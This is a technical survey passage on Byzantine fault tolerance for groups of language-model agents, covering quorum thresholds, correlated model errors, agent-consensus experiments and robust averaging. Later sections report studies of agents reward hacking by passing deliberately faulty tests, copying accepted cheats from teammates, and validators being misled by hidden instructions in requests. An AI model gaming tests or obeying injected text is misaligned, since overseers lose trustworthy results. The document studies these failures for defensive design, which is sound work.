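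Earlier research dealt with such standards through external validity. *Prioritized-MVBA* (2024) defines the application's check as a predicate computable in polynomial time, and *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (2026) still takes a validity function as given. Every honest node can run the function and get the same answer, so no honest node approves an invalid value. He and Yu use the term more narrowly, to mean that a certificate is well formed, with enough signatures from different validators on the same request. In the older, broader sense, an application that could compute V would use it as the check, and honest nodes would not approve bad changes. The honest quorum problem arises only when V exists as a standard but the nodes cannot compute it.

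Civit and colleagues study which validity conditions a consensus protocol can satisfy when message delays are unpredictable. If N is 3f or less, a protocol can satisfy only trivial conditions, under which some fixed decision is acceptable whatever the honest nodes propose. With more nodes, a protocol can satisfy a condition exactly when a node that has N − f proposals can compute a decision that is acceptable under every set of honest proposals compatible with them. Since these conditions depend only on the honest nodes and their proposals, they cannot express "safe for this database". Civit and colleagues leave external validity out of their main theory and sketch an extension for it, which they call incomplete. In that extension too, every node has a function that tests whether a value is allowed, such as a signature check.

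### Why votes alone cannot establish that a decision is right

He and Yu prove that no rule based only on votes can guarantee semantic validity. The rule may use anything the protocol can see, including who voted, how they voted and which request they signed. Applied to the backup job, the argument goes as follows:

1. Any useful rule must accept some record of votes. Otherwise the group could never approve anything.
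2. That record could arise in two situations. In one, the backup job writes only to its own table, and the change is safe. In the other, the job has a bug that overwrites customer records, but the evidence doesn't reveal the bug and the same nodes approve.
3. The rule has the same record in both situations, so it accepts the change in both.
4. Without some assumption about how often honest nodes make mistakes, nothing rules out the bad situation. It could even occur every time.

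Requiring a unanimous vote doesn't help, and neither does giving more weight to validators with a better reputation, because all the validators can be wrong.

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov used the same kind of argument to show that some faults are undetectable. It is a fairly weak result here, because it allows any pattern of errors, including one in which every validator approves every bad change. It is more useful for identifying what a guarantee needs in addition to votes. He and Yu conclude that at least one of these is necessary:

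- an oracle, meaning a deterministic procedure that computes V;
- a verifier that everyone trusts;
- independent evidence that rules out the bad situation, such as a proof that the job cannot write to customer records;
- a bound on how many honest validators will mistakenly approve the same invalid change.

An oracle, a verifier or independent evidence can determine whether a particular change is valid. A bound on mistakes can only make a wrong approval unlikely. Many decisions have no practical check, which is why He and Yu develop the bound.

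### Two budgets and three conditions

For an invalid change, let F be the number of honest validators that approve it. The safety budget e is the smallest number for which

P(F > e) ≤ δ,

where δ is a small probability that the operators choose, such as 5%. Byzantine validators do not count toward F, since f already covers them.

Let U be the number of honest votes that a valid change loses. The liveness budget u is the smallest number for which P(U > u) ≤ ε, where ε is another small probability. An honest vote is lost if the validator rejects the change, abstains, answers too late or describes the change in a form that does not match the others. For example, two access policies for a cloud storage folder can grant the same permission but list their fields in a different order. Their fingerprints then differ, and votes for one do not count toward the other. Converting both policies to a standard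 form solves this, but He and Yu warn that the conversion can also give different permissions the same fingerprint. One validator may take a wildcard to include subfolders while another does not, and their votes would then be combined even though they approve different permissions.

The threshold q must satisfy three conditions.

**An invalid change must fail.** At most f Byzantine validators and e mistaken ones will sign it, so q must be larger than their sum:

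q > f + e

**Two conflicting changes must not both pass.** This is the overlap condition from PBFT. Mistaken validators make no difference to it, because each of them signs only one of the two changes:

2q − N > f

**A valid change must be able to pass.** The f Byzantine validators may withhold their votes, and u honest votes may be lost. The rest must be enough:

q ≤ N − f − u

Suppose that N = 13, f = 2, e = 3 and u = 2. Invalid changes fail if q is more than 5. Conflicting changes cannot both pass if 2q is more than 15, so q must be at least 8. A valid change can count on 13 − 2 − 2 = 9 votes. The operators can therefore set q to 8 or 9. The table shows what happens as e grows and the other numbers stay the same:

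| Mistaken approvals, e | Lowest q that stops invalid changes | Lowest q that stops conflicting changes | Highest q that valid changes can reach | Possible q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 8 or 9 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8 or 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 10 | 8 | 9 | none |

With e = 6, the group still rejects a bad change that more than half of its 11 honest validators approve. With e = 7, no threshold works, because a bad change can pass at q = 9 and a good change is not guaranteed to pass at q = 10. The group has less room for lost votes. If u rises from 2 to 3, only q = 8 works, and if u rises to 4, no threshold works even if e = 0.

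When e and u are both zero, the conditions reduce to the classical requirement that N > 3f. A check that every honest node can run makes e zero, so the classical theory covers applications with a complete specification of results.

A cruder method counts every mistaken validator as Byzantine. In the example, the number of Byzantine validators becomes 2 + 3 = 5, and the group needs 3 × 5 + 1 = 16 nodes. This is wasteful because it protects against mistaken validators signing two conflicting changes, which they never do. With separate budgets, 11 nodes would be enough, with q = 7, if e and u stayed the same, but they might change because both depend on which validators are in the group. The cruder method also leaves out u. With 16 nodes and the usual quorum of 11, a valid change could fail if two Byzantine validators withheld their votes and four honest votes were lost.

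Agreement is certain as long as at most f validators are Byzantine and honest ones sign only once, but the other two guarantees hold only with some probability. If δ and ε are both 5%, both budgets hold with probability at least 90%. That may be too low when attackers can keep trying. If each invalid change independently has a 5% chance of passing, an attacker who submits 14 has a 51% chance of getting at least one through.

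The budgets also assume that the validators do not influence one another. In the design by He and Yu, each validator reviews the request alone. If the validators discussed it first, a Byzantine one might persuade honest ones to approve, and e would then depend on what the Byzantine validators said.

### Estimating the budgets

To estimate e and u, the operators run the group on a calibration set of cases in which they already know whether the change is valid. They count the mistaken approvals in each invalid case and the lost votes in each valid one. He and Yu require every case to have a defensible label, which may come from an executable test, a formal proof, a fixed policy rule or a documented expert decision. Labeling the cases therefore requires the specification that the validators lacked, because somebody has to determine V for each one.

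Labeling cases is easier than writing a general rule. Engineers can recognize a change that caused an outage as a mistake, even if they could not have written a rule beforehand to exclude it. But people are likely to label only the clearer cases reliably. If nobody can establish whether a case is valid, He and Yu recommend leaving it out of the estimate or reporting it as a separate source of uncertainty. Operators then learn little from the budgets about the unclear cases, for which they rely most on the validators' judgment.

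Showing that a probability is small also requires many test cases. If the operators test 500 invalid changes and the number of mistaken approvals never exceeds e, they can be 95% confident that it exceeds e in less than 0.6% of such cases. To show with the same confidence that it exceeds e less than once in a million cases, they would need to test about three million and never see it happen. He and Yu acknowledge that a few hundred examples cannot support a one-in-a-million claim.

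The estimates also go out of date, so He and Yu suggest that they should typically expire after 30 days, and immediately if anyone updates a model or changes the tools or documents the validators use. Until the operators repeat the calibration, the system should require approval from N − f validators or refer decisions to people.

### When an attacker chooses the cases

An average over past cases can be accurate and still give no protection against an attacker. Suppose that at most three of the 11 honest validators approve 98% of invalid changes, but nine approve the remaining 2%. At δ = 5%, the safety budget is e = 3, well below the approval threshold of 9. But an attacker who learns what the 2% have in common can submit only changes of that kind, and each one will pass without any Byzantine votes.

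He and Yu state that defending against such an attacker requires a bound that holds for every case the attacker could choose. Their formal definition of e for a whole domain, such as changes to access rights, covers the domain's worst case. But their calibration measures how often the number of mistaken approvals exceeds e in a sample, which supports only a claim about the average. Sampling cannot establish the worst case when the evidence includes free text, because an attacker can always write something that was not in the sample.

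If a hidden instruction, such as the sentence that misled one of the four reviewers, misleads many validators, they may all approve a wrong decision while following every voting rule. He and Yu offer two ways to account for this. The operators can choose an e that covers whatever the attacker might write, or increase f to include the validators that the attacker can influence. Either way, the operators need to know how many validators one text can mislead.

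### Errors that more copies do not remove

Adding validators does not remove errors that have a common cause. Suppose a flaw in one model leads every copy of it to approve a certain kind of invalid change, and that kind makes up 2% of all invalid changes. If the copies have enough votes to pass a change by themselves, the group will approve at least 2% of invalid changes, whether it has seven copies or seventy. He and Yu state the general lower bound that the probability of a wrong approval is at least the probability that the common cause occurs.

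They also refuse to treat validators as independent just because different companies built them. Recent experiments support this caution. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such pairs would have been less than one. By a standard statistical measure, the nine models provided as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

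If nine validators made the same pattern of errors when judging bad changes, all nine would approve more than 5% of those changes. At δ = 5%, the safety budget would be e = 9, and no threshold could stop every invalid change within that budget. The comparison is rough because the models had three possible answers, so nine wrong models did not necessarily agree, and because Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed.

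More capable models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right in 91–93% of cases, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their majority vote was still right 93.3% of the time, the highest rate of any group tested. A low error rate can therefore keep e small even when the remaining errors are strongly correlated.

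Agreement between models can also be informative. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used one model to generate 12 answers to each problem and agreement among different models to pick one. This worked better than the other practical methods on every benchmark where scores were not already near the maximum. The paper attributes the success to differences between the models' errors, though it also finds a floor of shared errors.

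These studies often summarize shared errors by the average correlation between pairs of judges, but this number does not determine e. Suppose that three validators each err half the time. In one group, either exactly one validator errs or all three do, and the four possible combinations are equally likely. In another group, either none err or exactly two do, again with four equally likely combinations. The errors of any two validators are uncorrelated in both groups, but all three err together a quarter of the time in the first group and never in the second. He and Yu therefore want operators to measure directly how many validators approve the same invalid change.

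### Whether anyone has measured the budgets

He and Yu did not measure e or u on real agents. Their evaluation consists of a plan for future experiments and a calculation with invented numbers, which they say "does not report experimental results". The calculation compares two groups of seven validators, with f = 1, and assumes lower e and u for the more diverse group. For seven copies of one model, they assume e = 5 and u = 2. Blocking invalid changes would then require q = 7, but a valid change could count on only four votes. For a group with three model families, they assume e = 2 and u = 1, which makes q = 5 the only threshold that works.

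He and Yu (2026) did test real models in an earlier paper, *Semantic Quorum Assurance*. The validators in their prototype have different models and roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They wrote 500 scenarios from templates, used 100 to calibrate the system and tested it on the rest. Each scenario came with conditions that the change had to preserve. A program used these conditions to label which changes were safe, and two authors checked the labels. The validators did not know which changes were safe.

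| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One agent reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Group running a single model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Diverse group | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Each of the 120 unsafe scenarios was run five times, so 0.3% is two wrong approvals in 600 runs. The single-model group did no better than one agent, as one would expect if its members shared most of their errors. But that group used a small, fast model, while the diverse group could also draw on two frontier models, so diversity may not account for the whole improvement. When He and Yu replaced the roles with generic instructions, the share of unsafe changes approved rose to 14.8%. It was 8.4% in a simulation where the validators' errors were fully correlated.

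These results do not provide values for e or u. The three conditions apply to a simple count of votes, but the prototype weights votes by each validator's record and confidence and lets some roles veto a change. The main results also leave out 40 scenarios that He and Yu labeled ambiguous. In one, an agent proposes replacing a database password, but the evidence does not show whether the programs that use it are ready for the new one. A cautious validator should reject such a change or ask for more information, but without that information there was no correct label for counting errors.

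## How experiments with language-model agents define correct behavior

A claim that a group of language-model agents "tolerated six malicious agents" depends on a rule for deciding which agents were malicious and which decisions were right. Experimenters usually supply this rule by assigning roles to the agents, using questions with known answers, or having other models score the output. The choice of rule strongly affects what a result implies about Byzantine fault tolerance.

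### Agreement from a prompt

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, assigned roles. They tested whether agents can reach agreement when a prompt describes the goal but gives no algorithm. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on one number. No number is better than any other. A round works as follows:

1. Each agent reads a summary of the previous round, with every agent's number and a shortened version of its reasons.
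2. It proposes a number, justifies it publicly and writes a private note on strategy.
3. It reads the new proposals and votes to stop or to continue.

The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. Berdoz and colleagues count a run as valid consensus if the honest agents all hold the same number at the end and at least one of them started with it.

In 600 games without malicious agents, using two open models from the Qwen3 family, only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. The model with 14 billion parameters succeeded in 67.4% of its games and the one with 8 billion in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Most failed games ran out of time.

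The wording of the prompt also mattered. The larger model succeeded in 59.1% of games when the prompt warned that malicious agents might be present, and in 75.4% without the warning. The agents also needed about half as many rounds without it. The paper describes the second prompt as leaving out any mention of malicious agents, but the version it prints says there are none. The improvement may therefore come partly from telling the agents that no one was malicious.

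An ordinary program would solve this version of the game in one round by having every node announce its number and then adopt the smallest. The agents had no such rule. Their instructions were to look at what most agents were proposing and to propose a value that would help the group agree. If two agents propose 10 and two propose 20, all four can follow these instructions by switching to the other value, which leaves the group as divided as before. A stalled game therefore doesn't show that any agent was faulty. In these experiments, "honest" means that an agent received the cooperative prompt, whereas in the theorems it means that a node follows a program.

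Berdoz and colleagues then took eight honest agents running the larger model and added one to four agents with a different prompt, which told them to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one such agent sharply reduced the number of successful games. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number, and mostly failed to settle at all. The stopping rule made this easier for the attackers. With four attackers in a group of twelve, stopping takes eight votes, so if the attackers withhold their votes, a single hesitant honest agent can keep the game going.

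A group with eight honest nodes satisfies N ≥ 3f + 1 for up to three Byzantine nodes, and these attackers were weaker than the theory allows because they had to send the same message to everyone. Even so, no protocol could guarantee valid consensus by this paper's standard, which requires the decision to be an honest node's own proposal. With 51 possible values, tolerating even one attacker under that standard requires at least 52 nodes. This limit does not explain the observed failures, because it concerns groups that settle on the wrong number.

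*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar result: prompted agents can fail to agree even when N is well above the 3f + 1 minimum, where a suitable algorithm would succeed. Both Qwen models are small by current standards, and the larger succeeded four times as often as the smaller, so these success rates are a poor guide to how frontier models would perform. A company can also leave the agreement protocol to ordinary software, as in the server reviews, and use the model only to produce the initial proposal.

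### Six malicious agents out of seven

Under the classical bound, a group of seven can tolerate two Byzantine nodes. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report perfect accuracy when six of the seven are Byzantine. Their method, CP-WBFT, answers questions from standard tests, so the specification is an answer key. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, and adopts a neighbor's answer if it receives one with higher confidence. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and counts supporters only to break a tie, so one confident agent can outweigh six doubtful ones.

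The six "malicious" agents were weaker models answering normally, with no attempt to mislead, such as GPT-3.5-turbo in a group whose honest agent was GPT-4o-mini. Zheng and colleagues selected ten questions from each test on which the stronger model does well and the weaker one badly. Even so, in one of the mathematics experiments, 70% of the seven agents' initial answers were correct. The malicious agents must therefore have been right at least 65% of the time, even if the honest agent made no mistakes.

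The perfect scores also depend on how the method measures confidence. In one version, the agents simply state it. In the other, a probe estimates it. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it works. Zheng and colleagues trained theirs on answers already marked right or wrong, so it estimates whether a new answer is correct. The table shows how often the group chose the right answer when every agent could hear every other:

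| Source of the confidence | Mathematics | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent states it | 90% | 30% |
| A probe estimates it | 100% | 100% |

When the voting rule uses the probe, it contains an approximate specification of correct results, learned from an answer key. Stated confidence did much worse on the safety questions, which test whether a model responds appropriately to requests that may sound dangerous. These questions are more like deciding whether a server change is safe than arithmetic questions are.

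The results of Zheng and colleagues do not conflict with the classical limit, though they describe them as exceeding it. The bound of 3f + 1 applies when faulty nodes may send anything, including a false confidence level, and honest nodes cannot check for themselves which message is true. The limit changes when they can, as it does when the commander's order carries an unforgeable signature. If every honest agent could recognize a correct answer, one agent that found it would be enough, however many others were wrong. CP-WBFT uses confidence in place of such a check, so it works as long as wrong answers come with low confidence.

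### When the attacker lies about its confidence

A Byzantine agent can claim to be certain. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having attackers send a wrong answer with a confidence of 1.0. If every agent hears the attacker, those with lower confidence adopt its answer.

Their alternative, Self-Anchored Consensus, ignores what the sender says about itself. Each receiver scores the answers with its own model:

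1. Each agent answers the question. It then asks its model to solve the problem again, compare the result with its answer, and give the answer a score from 0 to 1.
2. The agents exchange answers. Each agent scores every answer it receives in the same way.
3. Each agent looks at the answers that it scored below its own and discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are no more than F. F is the number of Byzantine neighbors it is supposed to tolerate.
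4. The model reads the remaining answers with their scores and writes a new answer, or keeps the old one.

The agents repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds. Suppose that F = 3, and that an agent gives its own answer 0.8 and the six others 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Five of these are below 0.8. The agent discards the three lowest and considers the answers it gave 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6.

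Lee and colleagues compared the methods in groups of seven agents, again using questions with known answers. The table shows the average accuracy of all seven before and after six rounds in which every agent receives messages from all the others. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions for school students.

| Test | Attackers | CP-WBFT | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, 30 questions | 1 | 69.0% → 14.3% | 69.5% → 69.5% |
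| Mathematics, 100 problems | 1 | 52.7% → 42.3% | 53.7% → 54.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 61.9% → 0.0% | 61.4% → 58.6% |
| HMMT 2025 | 3 | 57.1% → 5.7% | 57.1% → 53.3% |

The averages include the attackers, which start with no correct answers, so the initial figure cannot exceed 85.7% with one attacker or 57.1% with three. In the HMMT test, the four honest agents ran GPT-5.6-sol, a much stronger model than those in the other tests, and solved every problem before exchanging messages. Their accuracy fell to 10% under CP-WBFT, so using a capable model did not protect them from a voting rule that relies on senders being honest. Self-Anchored Consensus kept their accuracy at 93%, still below the 100% they had before communicating.

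The attack in these tests used stated confidence. A probe would help only if a trusted party could read each agent's activations directly, because a node controlled by an attacker can send false activations.

### A guarantee about scores

The mathematical guarantee for Self-Anchored Consensus assumes that no reliable agent has more than F Byzantine neighbors and that every agent has at least F + 1 neighbors. The full connectivity condition is stricter and also keeps the network from splitting into isolated groups after filtering. Under these conditions, a reliable agent always has at least one answer left to consider. Every answer it keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest score it gave to any reliable agent's answer, including its own.

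To see why, suppose a Byzantine answer survives the filter. If its score is at least as high as that of the receiver's own answer, the guarantee holds, because the receiver is reliable. Otherwise, the receiver must have discarded F answers that scored no higher. At most F − 1 can have come from other Byzantine neighbors, so at least one came from a reliable agent.

The guarantee concerns the receiver's scores, which may have little to do with the truth. If the receiver gives 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.3 to a correct answer from a reliable agent, it keeps the wrong answer, as the guarantee allows. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and remain wrong.

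The experiments also count an agent as Byzantine if it follows the protocol but sends a wrong answer, which is broader than the classical definition. In most of the tests, F = 3 covers one attacker and two weaker models. But the stronger models also initially answered about one in six commonsense questions wrong. If one of them and both weaker models get the same question wrong, the group has four Byzantine agents, including the attacker. The guarantee then no longer applies, and only someone with the answer key can tell.

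The attack was also rather easy to recognize, since each attacker sent a weak model's stored answer to a different question. A careful attacker would write a plausible solution with one hidden error, or include text meant to influence the model that scores it. Lee and colleagues list testing only one type of attack among the limitations of their work. The method also takes 91 model calls per question with seven agents and six rounds, compared with seven if each agent answers once.

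A model can often find errors in an exam answer by solving the problem again. The agents that review server changes could score one another's reviews the same way, but a reviewer that missed the bug in the backup job would probably give a high score to a review that also missed it.

### Choosing the answer with the highest score

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) proposes *DecentLLMs*, a design in which worker agents each write an answer and separate evaluator agents score the answers. Evaluators give every answer up to 20 points on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. The system combines the evaluators' scores using a geometric median, a kind of average that a few extreme scores cannot move much, and selects the answer with the highest result. Correct behavior for a worker thus means writing an answer that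 scores high, and an evaluator's score counts as reasonable if it is close to the other evaluators' scores.

Jo and Park assume that an honest worker may answer badly, but not much worse than expected under a known probability distribution. They never state that distribution. In their simulations, they made the Byzantine workers easy to identify by inserting advertisements into their answers and changing numbers at random.

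On 100 exam questions, the selected answer was correct 71 times. Jo and Park compare this with 64 and 50 for two designs in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. They did not run those votes, but assumed that the leader would propose the answer about a third of the way down the ranking in one design and halfway down in the other. The comparison therefore depends on how good one expects the leader's answer to be.

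Jo and Park also examined one question with ten answers and eight honest evaluators. The highest-scoring answer, at 88.2, was correct, but a wrong answer scored 83.0, higher than two other correct ones at 80.4 and 55.6. They then added evaluators that gave full marks to the Byzantine worker and zero to everyone else. The system still chose a correct answer with six of these evaluators. It failed with seven, although the eight honest evaluators were still the majority, because seven identical false scores can outweigh eight honest scores that differ from one another.

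Jo and Park show that one scoring system can select better answers than its assumed alternatives and withstand a minority of crude attackers. They do not prove that Byzantine robustness for language-model agents requires new ways of verifying output that no classical protocol provides, although Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, credits them with that proof.

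### Honest agents that copy a cheat

In all of these experiments, each agent keeps the same label throughout a run. Classical proofs can also assume that no message makes an honest node faulty, because the node's program prescribes a response to every message. But the messages a language model reads partly determine whether it stays honest.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) measured how strongly one agent's misconduct affects others. The experiments specify correct behavior unusually clearly. Agents receive programming problems in which one of the tests expects a wrong result, so every correct solution fails it. Their instructions forbid them to tamper with the tests or write code that recognizes particular test inputs, and tell them to stop and explain why if they cannot complete the task honestly. An agent that passes the faulty test has therefore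 almost certainly cheated. Language models that did not know the experimental condition checked the suspected cases.

Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, it cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16. Each team shared a record of its members' code that labeled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that could see an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that could see only honest work.

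Some problems may simply tempt more agents than others, so Vaid also planted the same cheats in otherwise identical records. The next table shows the share of agents that cheated in one of these experiments, depending on how many accepted cheats the record contained:

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

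The 44% in the first row is much higher than the 7% for agents working alone because these agents had also read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence had a similar effect on agents without teammates. The tendency to cheat also varies between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

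If the probability that an agent cheats rises from 4% to 94%, a group of seven that tolerates two Byzantine nodes becomes far more likely to exceed its limit. If the protocol forbids cheating and an attacker controls one agent, the group stays within the limit when at most one of the other six cheats. If each does so independently with probability 0.04, the group exceeds the limit 2.2% of the time. If the attacker gets a cheat accepted and the probability rises to 0.94, the group exceeds it almost every time. The number of faulty nodes then depends on what the attacker sends, and testing agents one at a time would not reveal this dependence.

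Rejecting the cheat only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, though the cheat was nearly always labeled as rejected. Similarly, a quorum in a voting group could correctly reject a bad proposal and still have more faulty nodes at the next decision because other nodes had read the proposal. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an accepted cheat looks like permission and because the record shows them code that works, which no honest teammate can provide.

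The effect spread further in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabeled code of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends on the task.

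Agents are more likely to carry the habit of cheating over to new work when they keep more context. In the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Restarting an agent may therefore restore much of its earlier behavior, somewhat like recovering an ordinary server from a clean copy.

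This kind of influence does not require an attacker. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) finds that some small models confidently agree on false claims when they discuss them in groups. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a way to make unproven mathematical statements pass an automatic check. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents found the fraudulent ones while looking for good techniques.

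Such cases are harder to interpret than Vaid's experiments because the agents that join in may already have been looking for a way to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes this point about OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board they were unlikely to find unless they were already exploring how to cheat.

Operators can partly restore the classical assumption by keeping agents from reading one another's work before they vote, as He and Yu do with their validators. However, this also prevents an agent from learning about a bug that another agent has found, and it doesn't protect against a sentence hidden in the request, because every agent has to read the request.

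## Robust averaging when honest outputs follow a distribution

Voting requires matching answers, which language-model agents rarely produce. When the answers are numbers, a group can instead average them using a rule that limits the effect of a few extreme values. Such rules assume that honest outputs lie close together or follow a common probability distribution (the honest distribution), rather than that each node has one correct output. The theory is well developed because engineers use it to synchronize clocks, combine sensor readings and train models on many computers.

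### Agreement within a margin

Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985), in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, replaced exact agreement with a weaker requirement. Each node starts with a number, and the honest nodes must finish with numbers that differ by at most a small margin ε. Every result must also lie between the lowest and highest honest starting values. When messages arrive on time, the algorithm needs N ≥ 3f + 1 nodes. In each round, every node does the following:

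1. It sends its current number to all the nodes, including itself.
2. It discards the f lowest and f highest of the N numbers it receives.
3. It takes the lowest remaining number and every f-th one after that, and adopts their average as its new number.

Suppose a network of seven nodes, each with a thermometer, can tolerate two Byzantine nodes. The five honest nodes read 20.6, 20.8, 21.0, 21.2 and 21.4 degrees. The two Byzantine nodes send 60 to some nodes and 0 to others.

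| Byzantine nodes send | Left after discarding | Numbers averaged | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 21.0, 21.2, 21.4 | 21.0 and 21.4 | 21.2 |
| 0 and 0 | 20.6, 20.8, 21.0 | 20.6 and 21.0 | 20.8 |

The honest values were up to 0.8 degrees apart and are now at most 0.4 apart. The gap at least halves in every round, so seven rounds bring it below 0.01. The results also stay within the honest range, because any Byzantine number higher than every honest one is among the two highest, which the node discards.

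Nodes do not vote for a value in robust averaging, so it does not matter that closeness is not transitive. However, the honest nodes finish with slightly different numbers, so the method is unsuitable when they need identical copies, as in state machine replication.

Dolev and colleagues still prescribe every message that an honest node sends, but not its starting value, and a bad starting value can make the result very inaccurate. Suppose the fifth honest node has a broken thermometer that reads 35 instead of 21.4. A node that also receives two 60s is left with 21.0, 21.2 and 35, and moves to 28 degrees. The guarantee holds because 28 lies between 20.6 and 35, even though the room is still at about 21.

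### Agreement on several numbers at once

Keeping each number within the honest range is not enough when the numbers must also satisfy a joint constraint, such as adding up to 1. Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, give an example that can be read as a disagreement about the cause of an outage. Three honest nodes each assign a probability of 2/3 to a different cause and 1/6 to each of the other two. If the group agrees on each probability separately, a fourth, Byzantine node may bring all three down to 1/6. Each probability is then within the honest range, but they add up to 1/2 instead of 1.

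Vaidya and Garg therefore require the result to lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Any weighted average of probabilities that add up to 1 also adds up to 1. For inputs with d numbers each, and messages that arrive on time, exact agreement of this kind is possible if and only if

N ≥ max(3f + 1, (d + 1)f + 1).

The number of dimensions matters because any node could be the Byzantine one. With f = 1, the result must lie in the hull of the remaining inputs no matter which node is left out. If three nodes hold the corners of a triangle, leaving out one at a time gives the three sides, and no point lies on all three. The same happens with d + 1 nodes in d dimensions, so a group that represented texts as lists of 1,000 numbers would need 1,002 nodes to tolerate one Byzantine node.

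Several papers accept a weaker condition to avoid this. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023) drops the hull condition to better approximate the honest average. *Fast Multidimensional Approximate Agreement with Optimal Resilience Using Ball Validity* (Milentijević and Schmid, 2026) instead uses the smallest ball that contains all the honest inputs. Its algorithm needs only N > 3f in any number of dimensions and keeps every result within √6 (about 2.45) times the ball's radius of the ball's center. Each round shrinks the radius of the smallest ball containing the honest values by at least 13%.

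The weaker condition again allows the bad result in the outage example. The ball around the three honest inputs has a radius of 0.41, and the point with 1/6 for every cause is 0.29 from its center.

### Training with Byzantine workers

In distributed training, a server sends the current model to N workers. Each worker runs it on some of its own data and returns a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the model's error would change with each parameter. The server averages the gradients, adjusts the model and starts the next step.

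An honest worker follows a program here too, but it usually draws its examples at random from data that the server cannot access. Honest workers therefore send different gradients, and the server has no correct gradient to compare them with. It has to rely on the assumption that honest gradients cluster.

Suppose a model has one parameter and four honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.0. A fifth worker is Byzantine.

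| Fifth worker sends | Mean of all five | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 21 | 1.1 |
| −9 | −1 | 0.9 |

A single worker can move the mean anywhere. If it sends −9, the mean becomes negative and the server adjusts the model in the wrong direction. But the worker cannot push the median outside the range 0.9 to 1.1.

Real gradients have millions of coordinates or more, and the median can be extended to them in several ways. The server can take the median of each coordinate, or a trimmed mean, which drops the f highest and f lowest values of each coordinate and averages the rest. Another rule, Krum, selects the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbors.

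Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a common measure for these rules. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any inputs x₁, …, x_N and every set S of N − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, x_N) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (1/|S|) Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖².

Here x̄ is the average of the inputs in S, and the sum runs over S, so the right-hand side is κ times the variance of those inputs. The condition has to hold for every S because nobody knows which inputs are honest. In the example, the honest variance is 0.025. When the fifth worker sends 101, the median's squared error is 0.01, or 0.4 times the variance. The mean's squared error is 400, or 16,000 times the variance, and it grows without limit as the fifth worker sends larger values, so no κ is large enough for the mean.

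### The best possible coefficient

No rule can have a κ below f/(N − 2f). Take N = 20 and f = 4, and suppose that sixteen workers send 0 and four send 1:

1. The sixteen zeros may be the honest inputs. Their variance is zero, so the rule has to output exactly 0.
2. The honest inputs may instead be twelve of the zeros and the four ones. Their average is 0.25 and their variance is 0.1875.
3. The rule sees the same inputs and outputs 0 again. Its squared error is now 0.0625, a third of the variance, and f/(N − 2f) = 4/12 is also a third.

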